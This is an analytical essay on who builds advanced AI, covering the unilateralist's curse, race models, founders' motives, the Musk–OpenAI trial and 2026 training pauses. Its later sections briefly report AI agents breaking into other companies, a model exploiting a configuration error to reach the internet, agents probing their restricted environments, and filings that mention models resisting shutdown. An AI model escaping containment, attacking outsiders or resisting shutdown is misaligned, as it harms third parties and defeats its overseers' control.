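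Real researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors are correlated. If half the variance of each person's error comes from a shared source, the chance that somebody goes ahead falls from 0.58 to 0.41 with five people, and from 0.82 to 0.54 with ten. If they shared the whole error, ten people would be no more likely to start the project than one. But shared error also makes it more likely that several people go ahead if anyone does. Among the ten, the average number who go ahead, given that anyone does, rises from 1.9 to 2.9. Several companies are now trying to build AGI, which could mean either that the whole field has made the same misjudgment or that the project is a good one.

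*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier working paper, also considers people who are biased or selfish. Optimism bias makes someone more likely to start a harmful project even when nobody else could start it, so it adds to the curse but isn't part of it. Selfish people can also start a project because they correctly judge that it is good for them, even though it is bad for everyone else. Both problems seem fairly likely in AI development, given how much money is involved.

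People who understand the curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if projects' true values are also normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1, each of four people should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1. This correction requires no communication, but everyone has to apply it. If five of the ten people in the example adopt that threshold and the other five don't, somebody still starts the bad project 62% of the time, and it is nearly always one of the five who didn't adopt it. Teaching humility to potential builders may therefore only remove the humble ones from the group that builds.

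*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong essay, objects that people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good, citing Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, though they suspected that people remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is important for deciding whether to stop a builder, but it matters less for predicting who the builder will be, because someone who is right when everyone else is wrong is still unusual.

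One of the essay's commenters pointed out that the result assumes everyone has the same idea of the common good, but the Catholic Church and Galileo, for example, did not. This point matters more for forecasting, because if people's values differ, those who go ahead will include people who made no factual mistake but care less about the harm.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions usually deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage, because later tests exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse is worst for small risks of enormous harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories.

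### Expecting AGI soon

The curse concerns whether a project is worth doing, but people also choose their work by whether they think it can be done. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace 2015, AI Impacts) compares public predictions of human-level AI made since 2000. The median AGI researcher expected it 18 years earlier than the median researcher in the rest of AI, and about 85% of the AGI researchers expected it sooner than that median AI researcher did.

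Selection could produce this gap even if everyone were equally well informed and reasonable. Researchers who think human-level AI is near are more likely to go and work on it, so AGI researchers will expect it sooner than those who stayed out of the field. Grace found it hard to imagine that none of the gap came from this. AGI researchers might also know more because they are closer to the work, or they might be subject to the planning fallacy, the tendency of people to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

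Grace tried to separate these explanations by plotting what share of each group expected human-level AI by each date. The planning fallacy might shorten every waiting time by the same fraction. Selection would make the AGI researchers' curve look like the early part of the AI researchers' curve, or like the whole curve with its early part weighted heavily. Expertise might show up as a narrower band of dates, or as dates that no well-informed forecaster picks. These possible curves look much alike, and the data roughly fit all of them. A colleague had also sorted the forecasters into groups quickly, from general knowledge and some Googling, so fine differences in shape wouldn't have meant much.

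Surveying the same people before and after they join the field would better show why AGI researchers are more optimistic. If selection is the cause, future AGI researchers are already optimistic before they join. If expertise or the planning fallacy is the cause, they become more optimistic afterwards. Unlike expertise, the planning fallacy should also distort their forecasts for their own project more than those for a rival's.

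Grace cared about the cause of the 18-year gap because it determines how far to trust AGI researchers' dates. The cause matters less for forecasting who will build AGI, since on all of these explanations the builders expect it sooner than their colleagues do. The gap is evidence only about dates, so it doesn't confirm that builders overrate the value of what they are building. A person who expects AGI soon may also fear it, and may join a company for that reason.

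### Resources

Few of the people willing to build advanced AI can afford a training run like the one for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose only three of the ten people in the example can pay for the project. If their wealth is unrelated to their opinions, the chance that somebody goes ahead falls from 0.82 to 0.40. But if those three are the most enthusiastic, the chance stays at 0.82, because the person with the highest estimate is always among them. So a shortage of money protects against the curse only if access to money doesn't depend on enthusiasm.

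Funding probably does follow enthusiasm to some extent. Investors barely filter anyone out when founders can pitch to many of them, because the curse applies to investors too. If each of the ten founders had to persuade one particular investor, and every investor judged the project independently and as well as the founders, the chance of a start would fall below a quarter. But a founder who pitches to twenty such investors has a 97% chance of finding at least one who wrongly thinks the project is good. Actual investors mostly ask whether a project will make money, which is a weaker check on whether it's good for the world.

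People also acquire resources because they want to use them. Bostrom and colleagues note, when discussing who should vote on a risky project, that some people can't undertake it only because they decided earlier that it was a bad idea and stopped developing the ability. For example, someone who concluded in 2015 that AGI was too dangerous to build probably doesn't own a data centre in 2026. So if the heads of all the frontier developers agree that AGI is worth building, that is weak evidence that it is.

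### Survival in competition

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between several teams to build AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by lowering its safety level when µ is small.

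Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

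Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 3 and e = 1, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because it lets teams see when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. Extra teams usually increase the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, with µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

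In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case where nobody knows anything, because people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Public benchmarks have since moved the field towards the bottom row of the table, although companies still keep some models private.

Secrecy may not be safer, though. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance and found that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Presumably a firm that can't see its rival's capabilities can't tell whether the rival is also holding back. The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level only once, so they don't have to sustain a slower pace.

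In the race model, the most capable team always wins, although people often take the model to show that reckless teams do. The teams all have the same level of enmity and the same attitude to disaster, so competition makes them all less safe without favouring reckless people.

Recklessness helps a team win only if its rivals are less reckless. Under the same scoring rule, a team that always sets its safety level 0.5 lower than its one rival wins 65% of the time when µ is 3, and 88% of the time when µ is 1 and skill matters less. Competition should therefore favor reckless builders mainly where skill matters little. Training a frontier model takes a lot of skill, which should weaken this effect, but the leading companies are close enough that a small cut in safety testing might still decide which is first.

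### Persons or positions

If competition drives everyone to behave alike, a forecaster might do better to study the positions and ignore the people in them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested something close to this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired 338 people for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

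Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and each player's appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict Unsafe play. The best predictor was whether the *opponent* had just played Unsafe, which raised the odds of Unsafe play by 80 to 90% in the fullest analyses. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker, since it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their original hypotheses had failed.

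This favours explaining behaviour by people's positions rather than their personal traits, but only partly. People who chose Unsafe in the first round, before seeing their opponent act, chose it more often later too, so players differed in some lasting way that the measure of risk appetite missed. Winners also tended to have played Unsafe more often than losers, as one would expect if competition selects risk-takers. And Fernández Domingos and Han put the players into the race, whereas real builders choose to enter it. An appetite for risk could therefore decide who enters even if it has little effect on how they behave afterwards.

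Incentives might lead people to build advanced AI even if they aren't optimistic about it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which rivals rush to deploy a technology even though each expects to lose by it, because the prize goes to whoever is first while failure harms everyone. Unlike a builder under the unilateralist's curse, who sincerely thinks the project is good, a builder in the suicide region may think it's terrible but expects a rival to go ahead.

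This result depends on what the rivals stand to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between racing and safety, and allows for a catastrophe that both consider worse than losing. In some cases, pausing is then rational for both. But they may disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Such disagreement brings the curse back, since whoever thinks the risk is lowest has the least reason to pause.

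Gan models how competition affects the speed of AI development. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed a common rule on how much computing power to put into research, this would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4%. In the model, competition for first place explains most of the difference. But the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition to match that speed, so the model shows only that competition could explain such a race.

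### Responsible employees in irresponsible companies

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, another LessWrong essay, applies the argument to positions inside a company. It describes a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If the company cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. It would therefore risk destroying the world, because that option loses 10% of the company's value on average, compared with roughly 20% for the safe one.

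The essay suggests several ways this could happen even if every employee would choose caution. Managers have a duty to shareholders, who want a return. The company may hire people who honestly underestimate the risk or are too shy to object. It may fire those who do object, and then each employee can reason that a replacement would do the same work. It may also split up information so that no team knows enough to recognise the danger. Nobody has to plan any of this, since companies that happen to work this way may do better than others. The essay doesn't claim that these possibilities explain what AI companies actually do, and its author suspects that the duty to shareholders may partly be a convenient excuse.

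A commenter who worked at OpenAI agreed with the essay about hiring, because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join. But the commenter doubted that splitting up information made much difference, and said people there don't really get fired for caring about extinction. According to the commenter, most employees don't take the risk seriously, and many senior ones no longer work for the money. They want to achieve something great in machine learning or help shape the future. These are one insider's guesses, but they suggest that investors' demands influence individuals less than the essay implies. The commenter also said that projects with an obvious use to the company get more resources and lead to promotions, so the company's incentives still shape what people work on.

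Another commenter thought the essay had left out a reason at least as important as those it listed. Many employees believe that their company's success makes the world *safer*, because if it failed, a worse company would take its place. The commenter found it worrying that people at so many companies believe this, since two rivals can't both be better than each other.

The belief that one can be trusted more than others also makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project is worth the same whoever does it. If each of five people instead adds 0.5 to their estimate of the project's value because they hold this belief, the chance that at least one of them starts a bad project rises from 0.58 to 0.84.

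The hiring argument doesn't really support the view that positions matter more than persons, because a company that hires people who underestimate the risk is selecting them for what they already believe. Its staff will differ from the typical researcher even if nobody's beliefs change after they join. The argument is also hard to test. If a company has no policy of hiring optimists, a critic can say that it selects them through "culture fit", and if that isn't true either, through something even less direct. The essay's author recognised this danger in the comments.

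### Would somebody else build it?

The OpenAI commenter had often heard colleagues say that if they didn't do the work, someone else would. This argument is stronger when more people could take over. If one of the ten people in the original example is about to start the project but changes her mind, at least one of the other nine will start it 79% of the time. If only three people have the resources, at least one of the remaining two will start it 29% of the time. The argument is therefore much stronger for an engineer, whose job many people want, than for the head of one of the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

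Even then, the replacement may be incomplete. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule for everyone. *a frontier ai company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that leaving the race could also change what governments do. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might kill everyone, politicians would probably notice. No frontier developer has tried this, so nobody knows how large the effect would be.

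*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says a company should be begging world leaders to stop the race if it thinks its rivals force it to go ahead. A forecaster can use this advice to test builders' motives. People who build only because their rivals do have good reason to support a rule that would bind all of them, so builders who say they are trapped and then lobby against such a rule probably have some other motive.

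## What founders and companies said, and what they did when it cost them

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all warned that AI could be catastrophic, and all went on building it. A forecaster who reasons from their motives has to decide how far to believe what they say. It helps to ask who the audience was, what the speaker lost by making the statement, and whether he spoke in public, in private or under oath.

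A statement is evidence of a motive only if people who have the motive are more likely to make it than people who don't, so a statement that nearly everyone in an industry makes is very weak evidence. As a made-up example, suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that a chief executive would give up profit for safety. If the executive publishes an essay on how much safety matters, which 95% of sincere executives and 85% of insincere ones would do, the estimate should rise only to 53%. If he instead holds back a finished product for safety reasons, which 30% of sincere executives would do in a given year but only 5% of insincere ones, the estimate should rise to 86%.

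An audience can influence what people say even when nobody is lying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice because they want the job, which would give the other companies a false idea of what attracts people. Private statements only partly avoid this problem, since even an email is written for a reader. An oath deters lies about dates and documents more than lies about motives, because it's hard to prove what somebody wanted nine years ago.

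The risk warnings in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) are weak evidence of what anyone at the company fears. An American company has to file this document before it sells shares to the public, and investors can sue if it contains a false statement or leaves out a danger. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to list dangers that may not worry the founders. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, these include models that might resist shutdown and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, found that the filing also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk.

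Promises in filings would be better evidence, but companies avoid making them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's filing, where it means developing AI for humanity's benefit. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that it can't assure them it will achieve that purpose.

### People who feared AI and went on to build it

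In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he told Elon Musk by email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December they founded OpenAI with several others.

The email to Musk was private, but Altman still had a reason to sound worried, because Musk was rich and had been calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons since the previous summer. The email is useful to a forecaster for its argument. Fear alone might have led someone to campaign against AI, but a person who also thought it was coming anyway, and who trusted himself more than Google to build it, would start a rival to Google, as Altman did within seven months.

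Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI, and later that month he signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. A pause would have given his new company time to catch up, so signing required no sacrifice and might have helped him.

In 2011, after co-founding DeepMind, Shane Legg told readers of the forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind had no product to advertise, though some of its early investors shared the worry. His concern was tested after Google bought the company in 2014. The founders spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal, and Legg stayed at the company.

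Of the founders, Amodei has written the most about his own motives. He trained as a biologist and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought it would speed up the search for cures. He soon saw dangers serious enough that he questioned whether to work in the field at all, and concluded that the size of the danger depended on how people built the technology. In 2016 he co-wrote a paper on AI safety, and in 2021 he and six others from OpenAI founded Anthropic. He published this account eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it isn't neutral. But he co-wrote the 2016 paper when safety research brought little money or prestige.

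Amodei had given a more personal reason two months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Someone with that history will probably think that a long pause would kill people. This helps explain why he asks the industry to slow down but calls stopping undesirable, which looks hypocritical to people who think only about the danger.

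Geoffrey Hinton was franker than any of them. He told the New Yorker in 2015 that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he did the research anyway, he said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", echoing Oppenheimer. The admission was embarrassing and gained him nothing, so it deserves more weight than most claims of noble motives. Hinton stayed at Google until May 2023, when he left at 75 to speak freely about the dangers. A 35-year-old researcher would have given up much more by leaving.

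Of these five, only Hinton stopped. Fear influenced where the others worked and what they said about the work, but they kept building AI. Anyone predicting from how people ought to behave would have been badly wrong, because they would have assumed that people who think a machine might kill everyone would not build it.

The pattern is easy to exaggerate, however, because these men are famous for having built AI, and plenty of people feared it and built nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people were working in AI in 2015 and 500 of them took the risk of extinction seriously. Suppose also that 20 of the 10,000 went on to lead frontier developers, and that 10 of those leaders came from the fearful group. Then 2% of the fearful became leaders, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. Fear would be a strong clue, even though 98% of the people who had it would not have led a frontier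 developer.

People don't fear a machine they think is impossible, so the most likely explanation is that fear and ambition both come from an early expectation of AGI, which also sets builders apart from their colleagues.

### The emails, the journal and the testimony

Musk sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the company's charitable mission. The trial, held in Oakland in April and May 2026, put years of private messages into evidence.

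OpenAI's founders mostly agreed that they needed a lot of money. After an OpenAI system beat a top professional at the video game Dota 2 in 2017, Musk said they needed far more capital, according to testimony by Altman reported in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, told jurors that progress in AI needs a big computer because the brain is a big computer. In 2018 Musk wrote to his co-founders that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He donated $38 million himself over several years.

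These messages are good evidence about incentives but much poorer evidence about motives, because anyone who wanted OpenAI to keep up with Google needed billions, whether they wanted to save the world or get rich.

The founders fell out over control. According to *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026), Altman testified that Musk first demanded 90% of the planned for-profit company and later insisted on a majority. Musk was asking the court to remove Altman from his job, so Altman had a strong reason to make him look greedy. But the emails support Altman's general account. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He added that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create.

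In the same email, Sutskever asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their most important donor by sending that email, so they probably meant it. Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. He later tried to fold OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and left after the others resisted.

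Brockman also kept a journal, parts of which became public through the case. A journal has no audience, so it should be the best evidence of motive. In the autumn of 2017 he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. That November he wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and turn it into a company without him, and called the idea "morally bankrupt". OpenAI accused Musk's side of quoting the journal out of context.

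People write thoughts in journals that they never act on, so the two entries don't settle what Brockman wanted, but together they make it likely that he cared about both the mission and the money. His actions are clearer. OpenAI's leaders created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, after Musk had left, and Brockman stayed to help run it.

Several witnesses attacked Altman's honesty. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board that dismissed him in 2023, described concerns about his truthfulness. Both had reason to defend that dismissal. In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that the documents and every other important witness corroborated Altman, while nobody corroborated Musk, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).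 For a forecaster, what the two men wrote in 2017 is safer evidence than what either remembered in 2026.

### What the jury decided and what it left open

The jury decided that Musk had sued too late. A Chinese legal analysis on Mondaq explains that the verdict form began with whether the statute of limitations barred his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The nine jurors unanimously answered yes for both claims, so they did not have to answer the questions about what OpenAI had done. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, gives the time limit as three years.

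The jurors deliberated for less than two hours. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, 18 May, and dismissed the claims.

Nobody has therefore decided whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman broke it or enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Microsoft helped them. After the verdict, one of OpenAI's lawyers said it confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Musk said the judge had handed out a licence to loot charities. The verdict supports neither statement. It implies that Musk had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued, which fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI kept him in the dark.

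Musk has said he will appeal. His competition claims about OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft are still pending, as are OpenAI's counterclaims against him. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about the competition claims, given how fiercely AI companies compete, and in July she appointed a mediator. None of the remaining claims concerns whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, so unless Musk wins an appeal, a court may never rule on that.

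### Promises that became expensive

A promise is more informative than an opinion because keeping it may later require a sacrifice. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what someone's choice then shows about their priorities.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and in 2025 it converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The founders evidently cared more about competing to build advanced AI than about keeping OpenAI a pure nonprofit. But founders would have made the same choice whether they feared Google or wanted to become billionaires.

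OpenAI's promise to its safety researchers is a better test, because fundraising can't explain what happened to it. In July 2023 the company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling superhuman AI. Keeping the promise meant taking computing power from products and other research. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its share.

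In its Charter, OpenAI makes a much larger promise. It says that if another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI has given up nothing for this promise so far, because it decides whether a rival qualifies. Altman now agrees with Amodei about pacing frontier AI development, so Anthropic sounds like a plausible candidate, but the two companies are still competing hard.

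Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, was to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense while competitors were blazing ahead.

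That is a reason, but it was an equally good one in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had plenty of competitors. Anthropic was then a small laboratory with modest sales and would have lost fairly little by pausing, but by 2026 a pause might have lost it billions of dollars and its place among the leading laboratories. The promise was therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic would accept once it was ahead.

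Dropping the promise was also a poor guide to what Anthropic would do, since nine months later it announced a delay without waiting for its rivals. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the filing that the company wouldn't pace frontier development on its own. That reading was reasonable, but within five weeks it looked too strong. A company that withdraws a promise wants to keep its options open, and it may still choose the cautious one.

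### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

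OpenAI later said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If the leading companies are about three months apart, an eleven-day pause gives up roughly an eighth of a lead. That is a real loss, though not a large one, and OpenAI had little choice, because a company whose agents have just attacked outsiders risks lawsuits and regulation if it carries on as before. Outsiders also have to take much of the repair work on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, found further weaknesses and hadn't verified the fixes.

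Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably harder, since OpenAI had a model and a plan to sell it. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, so it lost only weeks of sales.

Meta disclosed in August that one of its Muse models had hacked another company during a badly configured security test. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Zuckerberg is not known for predicting disaster from AI. If he too delays a model when the alternative is a scandal, forecasters can infer little about anyone's beliefs from this kind of delay.

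Anthropic delayed training its next model without a scandal of that kind. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

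Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The delay sets Anthropic back by less than that, since the company is continuing its smaller-scale research, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

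The most hostile account, Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so nobody can check that it moved. The post, written by a programmer, also cites the October filing, in which Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining a model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft. Anthropic described the delay as a risk in that filing, then presented it publicly as leadership a month later.

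The filing's disclosure of the delay helps Anthropic's case more than the blogger seems to think. A company that invented a delay to look virtuous would have no reason to mention it first in a document where false statements carry legal liability and the news might deter buyers. The blogger accepts that the schedule changed. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and could in principle check the dates.

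Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that a rise of about 7% that morning coincided with the stock's entry into global indexes, which forced index funds to buy it. Nobody can say how much of the increase the essay caused. But the founders own a lot of shares, so the announcement plainly wasn't much of a financial sacrifice that day.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is better evidence. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If selling Mythos would have raised revenue by a tenth, the four-month delay cost about $1.1 billion. The tenth is a guess, and the size of the lost lead is Amodei's own estimate. Still, Anthropic was holding back a finished model while it was growing very fast.

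| Statement or aim | Cost when tested | Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015: develop AI as a nonprofit | Billions of dollars a year that donors weren't offering | Created a for-profit arm in 2019 and converted it in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of its secured computing power for controlling superhuman AI | Computing power for products and other research | Dissolved the team in 2024 |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind, whatever rivals do | Possibly its place at the frontier | Dropped the unilateral promise in February 2026 |
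| Anthropic, 2026: release Mythos only with adequate safeguards | Part of a lead of several months | Held it back from February to June |
| OpenAI, 2026: contain its agents before training further | 11 days of frontier training in September | Paused, then resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, 2026: release only models that stay within their authority | About seven weeks until the next Astra model | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
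| Meta, 2026: make Muse safe and secure before release | A later launch | Delayed the model |
| Anthropic, 2026: slow down so that safety can keep up | At least six weeks of pretraining | Moved the start from November to January |

The companies accepted delays of days, weeks or a few months, but they broke or withdrew the open-ended promises, which could have lost them their place in the race. A forecaster should therefore expect the eventual builder to pause after a frightening incident, and perhaps before one, then carry on. There is no evidence in the record that any of these companies would drop out.

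Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks Amodei's measures fall far short. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the United States to seek an international agreement with China. He may be right that the danger warrants these steps, but treating them as a forecast would repeat the mistake of starting with what builders ought to do.

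### Concern, promotion, ideology and control

Amodei says he fears AI but thinks careful people should build it, because others will build it anyway. This explanation fits the 2015 email, the founding of Anthropic and the willingness to make moderate sacrifices. If it is right, builders should also want a law that binds their rivals, and they now do. Amodei has proposed that Congress make frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Altman and Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and OpenAI has started publishing a commercially sensitive measure of its progress so that companies can agree on thresholds.

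But almost any behaviour fits this explanation. Anthropic could say that it is speeding up because it needs to lead in order to set an example, or that it is slowing down to set one. Amodei admits that being ahead makes his example more powerful but also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic's race for safety draws others into its race for superintelligence, which is not worth it if even the safest company isn't safe enough. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Even if he is sincere, he might not notice when that point came, because he would be judging his own life's work.

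The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the industry, argued in 2025 that companies keep saying AGI is near because this attracts investment, and that warnings of extinction help by making flawed products seem all-powerful. It cites the agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a contract needs a threshold that accountants can check. The institute also based its case partly on how shallow the models were at the time, and the models of 2026 have weakened that part.

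The institute's central claim, however, is about who benefits from the talk, and it could be true even if every founder believes what they say. As an account of motives, the commercial explanation does not easily explain Legg's remarks in 2011 or Hinton's in 2015, which sold nothing. It explains the S-1 even less well. If fear of extinction attracted money, Anthropic would have filled its pitch to investors with it. Mowshowitz found instead that the company mentioned existential risk briefly and played down its willingness to pay for safety. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

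In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to the ideology of several overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements back to eugenics. Many people in these movements expect technology to produce a vastly better future, populated by enhanced humans or digital minds. Gebru and Torres argue that this vision led people to pursue AGI and to treat the harm it does to living people as secondary.

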